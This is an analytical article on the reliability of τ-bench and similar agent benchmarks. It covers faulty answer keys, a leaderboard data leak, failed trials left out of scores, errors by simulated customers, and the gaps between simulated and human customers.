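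This also fits the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, who found that accuracy rose on the clean set but consistency didn't reliably improve. The agents' stated confidence matched their results better on that set, since errors in the answer key no longer caused confident, correct agents to fail.

τ-bench is not unusually faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, that found problems in 28 tasks, about a third of the total. In 57% of these, the grader's requirements didn't match the instructions. Another common problem, in 43%, was that software or web content outside the benchmark had changed since its release. A task of that kind can become harder or impossible over time, so an agent tested a year later may get a lower score for the same ability.

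### A leak that favoured one agent

A method can also gain an unfair advantage even when the tasks are sound. On December 8, 2025, Princeton removed an agent from its leaderboard because the worked examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test. Princeton called this a critical data leak in its notice on *TAU-bench Airline*.

The notice doesn't report how much the leak raised the agent's scores, but an invented example shows how the effect could differ by metric. Suppose the leaked examples reveal the answers to ten of 50 tasks and raise the agent's success probability on each from 0.3 to 1. Average success then rises by 14 percentage points, pass@4 by 5 and pass^4 by 20. Pass@4 rises least because the agent already had a 76% chance of passing each of those tasks at least once in four runs. An agent that has seen the answers can therefore look very consistent, and running it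 more times won't reveal the leak.

### IRMA's results on the cleaned tasks

Faulty answer keys may have caused IRMA's rank reversal on the original airline tasks. Mishra and colleagues also published results after removing 16 tasks whose answer keys they considered wrong, and then after removing three more whose customer instructions they considered faulty. The table gives the scores in percent, with pass@5 again calculated from pass^1 to pass^5. It leaves out self-reflection because its published scores on the cleaned sets correspond to a different number of tasks.

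| Tasks kept | Method | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 50 | IRMA | 45.2 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All 50 | Function calling | 42.4 | 20.0 | 70.0 |
| All 50 | ReAct | 39.6 | 18.0 | 66.0 |
| 34 | IRMA | 57.1 | 41.2 | 70.6 |
| 34 | Function calling | 55.3 | 29.4 | 82.4 |
| 34 | ReAct | 49.4 | 26.5 | 76.5 |
| 31 | IRMA | 62.6 | 45.2 | 77.4 |
| 31 | Function calling | 60.0 | 32.3 | 87.1 |
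| 31 | ReAct | 52.3 | 29.0 | 77.4 |

After each of the two rounds of cleaning, IRMA still leads function calling on average success and pass^5, and function calling still leads on pass@5. The only change in order is that IRMA and ReAct tie on pass@5 in the smallest set. IRMA and function calling also keep their order on the 105 retail tasks that remain after cleaning. Function calling leads on average success (63.8% to 62.5%) and calculated pass@5 (91.4% to 83.8%), while IRMA leads on pass^5 (41.0% to 28.6%).

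Function calling passed 13 of its 95 trials on the 19 removed airline tasks. It passed eight of the tasks at least once but none all five times, so these tasks had contributed to its pass@5 but not to its pass^5.

When Mishra and colleagues removed faulty tasks, IRMA's lead on pass^5 widened, which they take as evidence that IRMA copes better with such tasks. They report that its lead over function calling, averaged over the two domains, grew from 10 points to 16.1. But in their tables the lead after the removal is 12.6 points, and the 16.1 matches IRMA's lead over ReAct. On the airline tasks, the lead over function calling shrank from five tasks to four. It rose from 10.0 to 12.9 percentage points only because there were fewer tasks left to divide by.

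Removing the faulty tasks can correct a bias, but it leaves a smaller sample and doesn't make the result more certain. On the remaining 31 tasks, IRMA's lead over function calling on pass^5 is about 1.1 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, versus 1.2 on the full set.

### Repairs in the Japanese version

A benchmark's designers can repair faulty tasks instead of removing them. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated three domains of a later version of τ-bench into Japanese and repaired the invalid tasks it found. Six of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks needed repairs unrelated to the translation, even though others had already revised the benchmark.

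Some answer keys were wrong. The instructions for one airline task limited the trip to three hours including layovers, but the answer key required a flight that took seven and a half. In three other airline tasks, the only repair was to specify a payment or refund method, because the original instructions allowed more than one. If a perfect agent had a 50% chance of passing each of those three tasks on each run, it would average 97% across the 50 tasks, with a pass@8 of almost 100% and a pass^8 of about 94%.

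In the English version, 11 models passed between 17% and 50% of their trials on the six invalid airline tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28%, compared with 95% on the 41 tasks that needed no changes. It passed 78% of its trials on the repaired Japanese versions of the six tasks. Both the language and the tasks changed, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Japanese on the unchanged tasks, so the language is unlikely to explain the rise.

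Yano and colleagues looked for invalid tasks by running each one three times with the model GLM-5.2-FP8 and examining the tasks it failed at least twice. This method can find tasks whose answer key rejects correct work, but it is likely to miss tasks whose checks accept bad work, because those runs pass.

Auditors can also disagree about what counts as a fault. In one retail task, the answer key had the agent exchange an item for an identical one. Cuadron and colleagues judged the key wrong because they read the policy as requiring a different option. Yano and colleagues found three retail tasks in which the agent was supposed to refuse such an exchange, decided that the policy didn't state this rule, and changed the tasks to allow the exchange. An agent that always refuses identical exchanges would therefore pass every run of such a task under one reading and fail every run under the other.

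### Failed runs missing from the score

Yano and colleagues also found a fault in how τ-bench combined results. If a model returned an empty response or a badly formatted tool call, the software treated it as a technical error, retried up to three times, and left the trial out of the score if the error persisted. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended 75 of its 150 airline trials with empty responses but scored 93.3%, the highest of the 11 models compared. When Yano and colleagues counted such errors as failures, its score fell to 28.7%, the lowest.

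The 75 empty responses explain only part of the drop. If they counted as failures and the other 75 trials still scored 93.3%, the overall score would be 46.7%. Badly formatted tool calls and the lost retries probably account for much of the rest. The change made little difference for the stronger models.

Leaving out failed runs distorts pass^k even more than average success. Suppose two of a task's four trials end in empty responses and the other two pass. If the software drops the empty ones, average success, pass@2 and pass^2 are all 1. If it counts them as failures, average success is 0.50, pass@2 is 0.83 and pass^2 is 0.17.

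Dropping a trial is reasonable when the fault lies outside the agent, so Yano and colleagues still discard trials in which the simulated customer produces such an error. But it isn't always clear whether the agent is at fault. τ-bench's prompt told models to write in a structured data format, and in Japanese this led Kimi-K3 to send customers raw data instead of ordinary sentences. The grader counted those runs as failures. Kimi-K3's retail score of 49.1% in Japanese may reflect the prompt more than its ability to serve Japanese customers.

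### When the simulated customer makes the mistake

The simulated customer can also depart from its instructions. Mishra and colleagues print a run of the Mei Davis task in which both the customer and the agent contributed to the failure. The customer asks for "cheaper" versions of the bed and chair, although her instruction says the cheapest. She then agrees to the return and both exchanges, which the policy doesn't allow together. The agent processes the return, and the store's software blocks the exchange. The database ends up correct, but the agent has only told her that she would save $14.18 on one item and $27.46 on the other. It never writes the total of $41.64 that the grader looks for.

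In the Japanese tests, Yano and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read each failed conversation and assign blame for the failure. These judgments are approximate, because judging models often disagreed with people in Im's study. The table shows the results for two agents on 342 retail trials each, with the same model playing the customer.

| Agent | Passed | Agent at fault | Simulated customer at fault | Benchmark at fault |
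| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2-FP8 | 279 | 23 | 36 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 291 | 29 | 16 | 6 |

For GLM-5.2-FP8, the simulated customer caused more failures than the agent. If the customer's errors made 10.5% of runs fail at random on every task, a perfect agent's pass^8 would be 41%. At the 4.7% rate for Qwen3.5-397B, it would be 68%. The loss would be smaller if the errors were concentrated on a few tasks. Yano and colleagues suspect that the customer model follows its instructions less faithfully in Japanese than in English, so these rates may not apply to the original benchmark.

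The two rates also suggest that the agent's behaviour affects how often the simulated customer makes mistakes. Mishra and colleagues found that simulated customers usually depart from their instructions late in a conversation. In successful airline runs, self-reflection took 8.3 more turns than IRMA. Some of IRMA's advantage on pass^5 could therefore come from giving the customer less time to depart from its instructions, though nobody has measured how much.

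### Tests with human customers

Changing only the model that plays the customer can move an agent's score by more than the gap between many competing methods. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a gpt-4o agent three times on all 115 retail tasks with each of four customer models. The agent averaged 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two developers testing the same agent could therefore report scores about nine points apart because they used different customer models.

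They also replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant played the customer in four of 18 retail tasks. To choose the 18, the researchers had run every retail task five times with gpt-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each number of passes from zero to five. The agent's average success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% with the simulated customer, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

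The differences were largest on particular groups of tasks. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users on the three tasks it had never passed with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on those it had passed in three of five simulated attempts. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

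Some of this would happen even with a perfect simulator. If p = 0.2 for a task, the agent fails all five runs 33% of the time, so a set of tasks chosen for having no passes will include some that the agent can sometimes do. The agent would probably have passed some of them in new runs with the same simulated customer. Comparing the runs with people to new simulated runs would separate this effect from a real difference in behaviour.

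The agent's success rate also varied between groups of people. It succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. Testing with a single simulated customer can't reveal this variation, and a company's success rate will depend on who its customers are.

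A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), covered both of τ-bench's original domains. It recruited 451 people in the United States and collected three human conversations for each of the 165 tasks, then ran the same GPT-5.2 agent with 31 customer models. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the human conversations. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose customer models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

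A likely reason is that simulated customers are unusually helpful. When gpt-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% for people. It was polite in 49% of messages, compared with 15% for people. In one return request, the human customer gave details only when asked and took eight turns, while gpt-4o finished in three. In a test on 50 tasks, prompting the model to act more like a real customer made some of its behaviour more realistic but made the agent's success rates less like those with people.

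Human role-players aren't a perfect reference either. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer for 62% of 45 failed conversations with human role-players and 40% of 45 with simulated customers. Unlike real customers, participants have a script, and forgetting part of it fails the task because the grader expects one particular database. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations whose role-play passed a check by a judging model, so their participants may have been more careful than ordinary customers.

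Their participants also often disagreed with the grader. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had graded as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had graded as passes. Some disagreement is to be expected, because customers can't see the database and may not notice a wrong refund. A correct refusal can also pass the benchmark without giving the customer what they wanted.

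Both human studies used a single agent, so they show how much a customer model can change one agent's score but not whether it changes the ranking of several agents. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing many agents with simulated customers, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.
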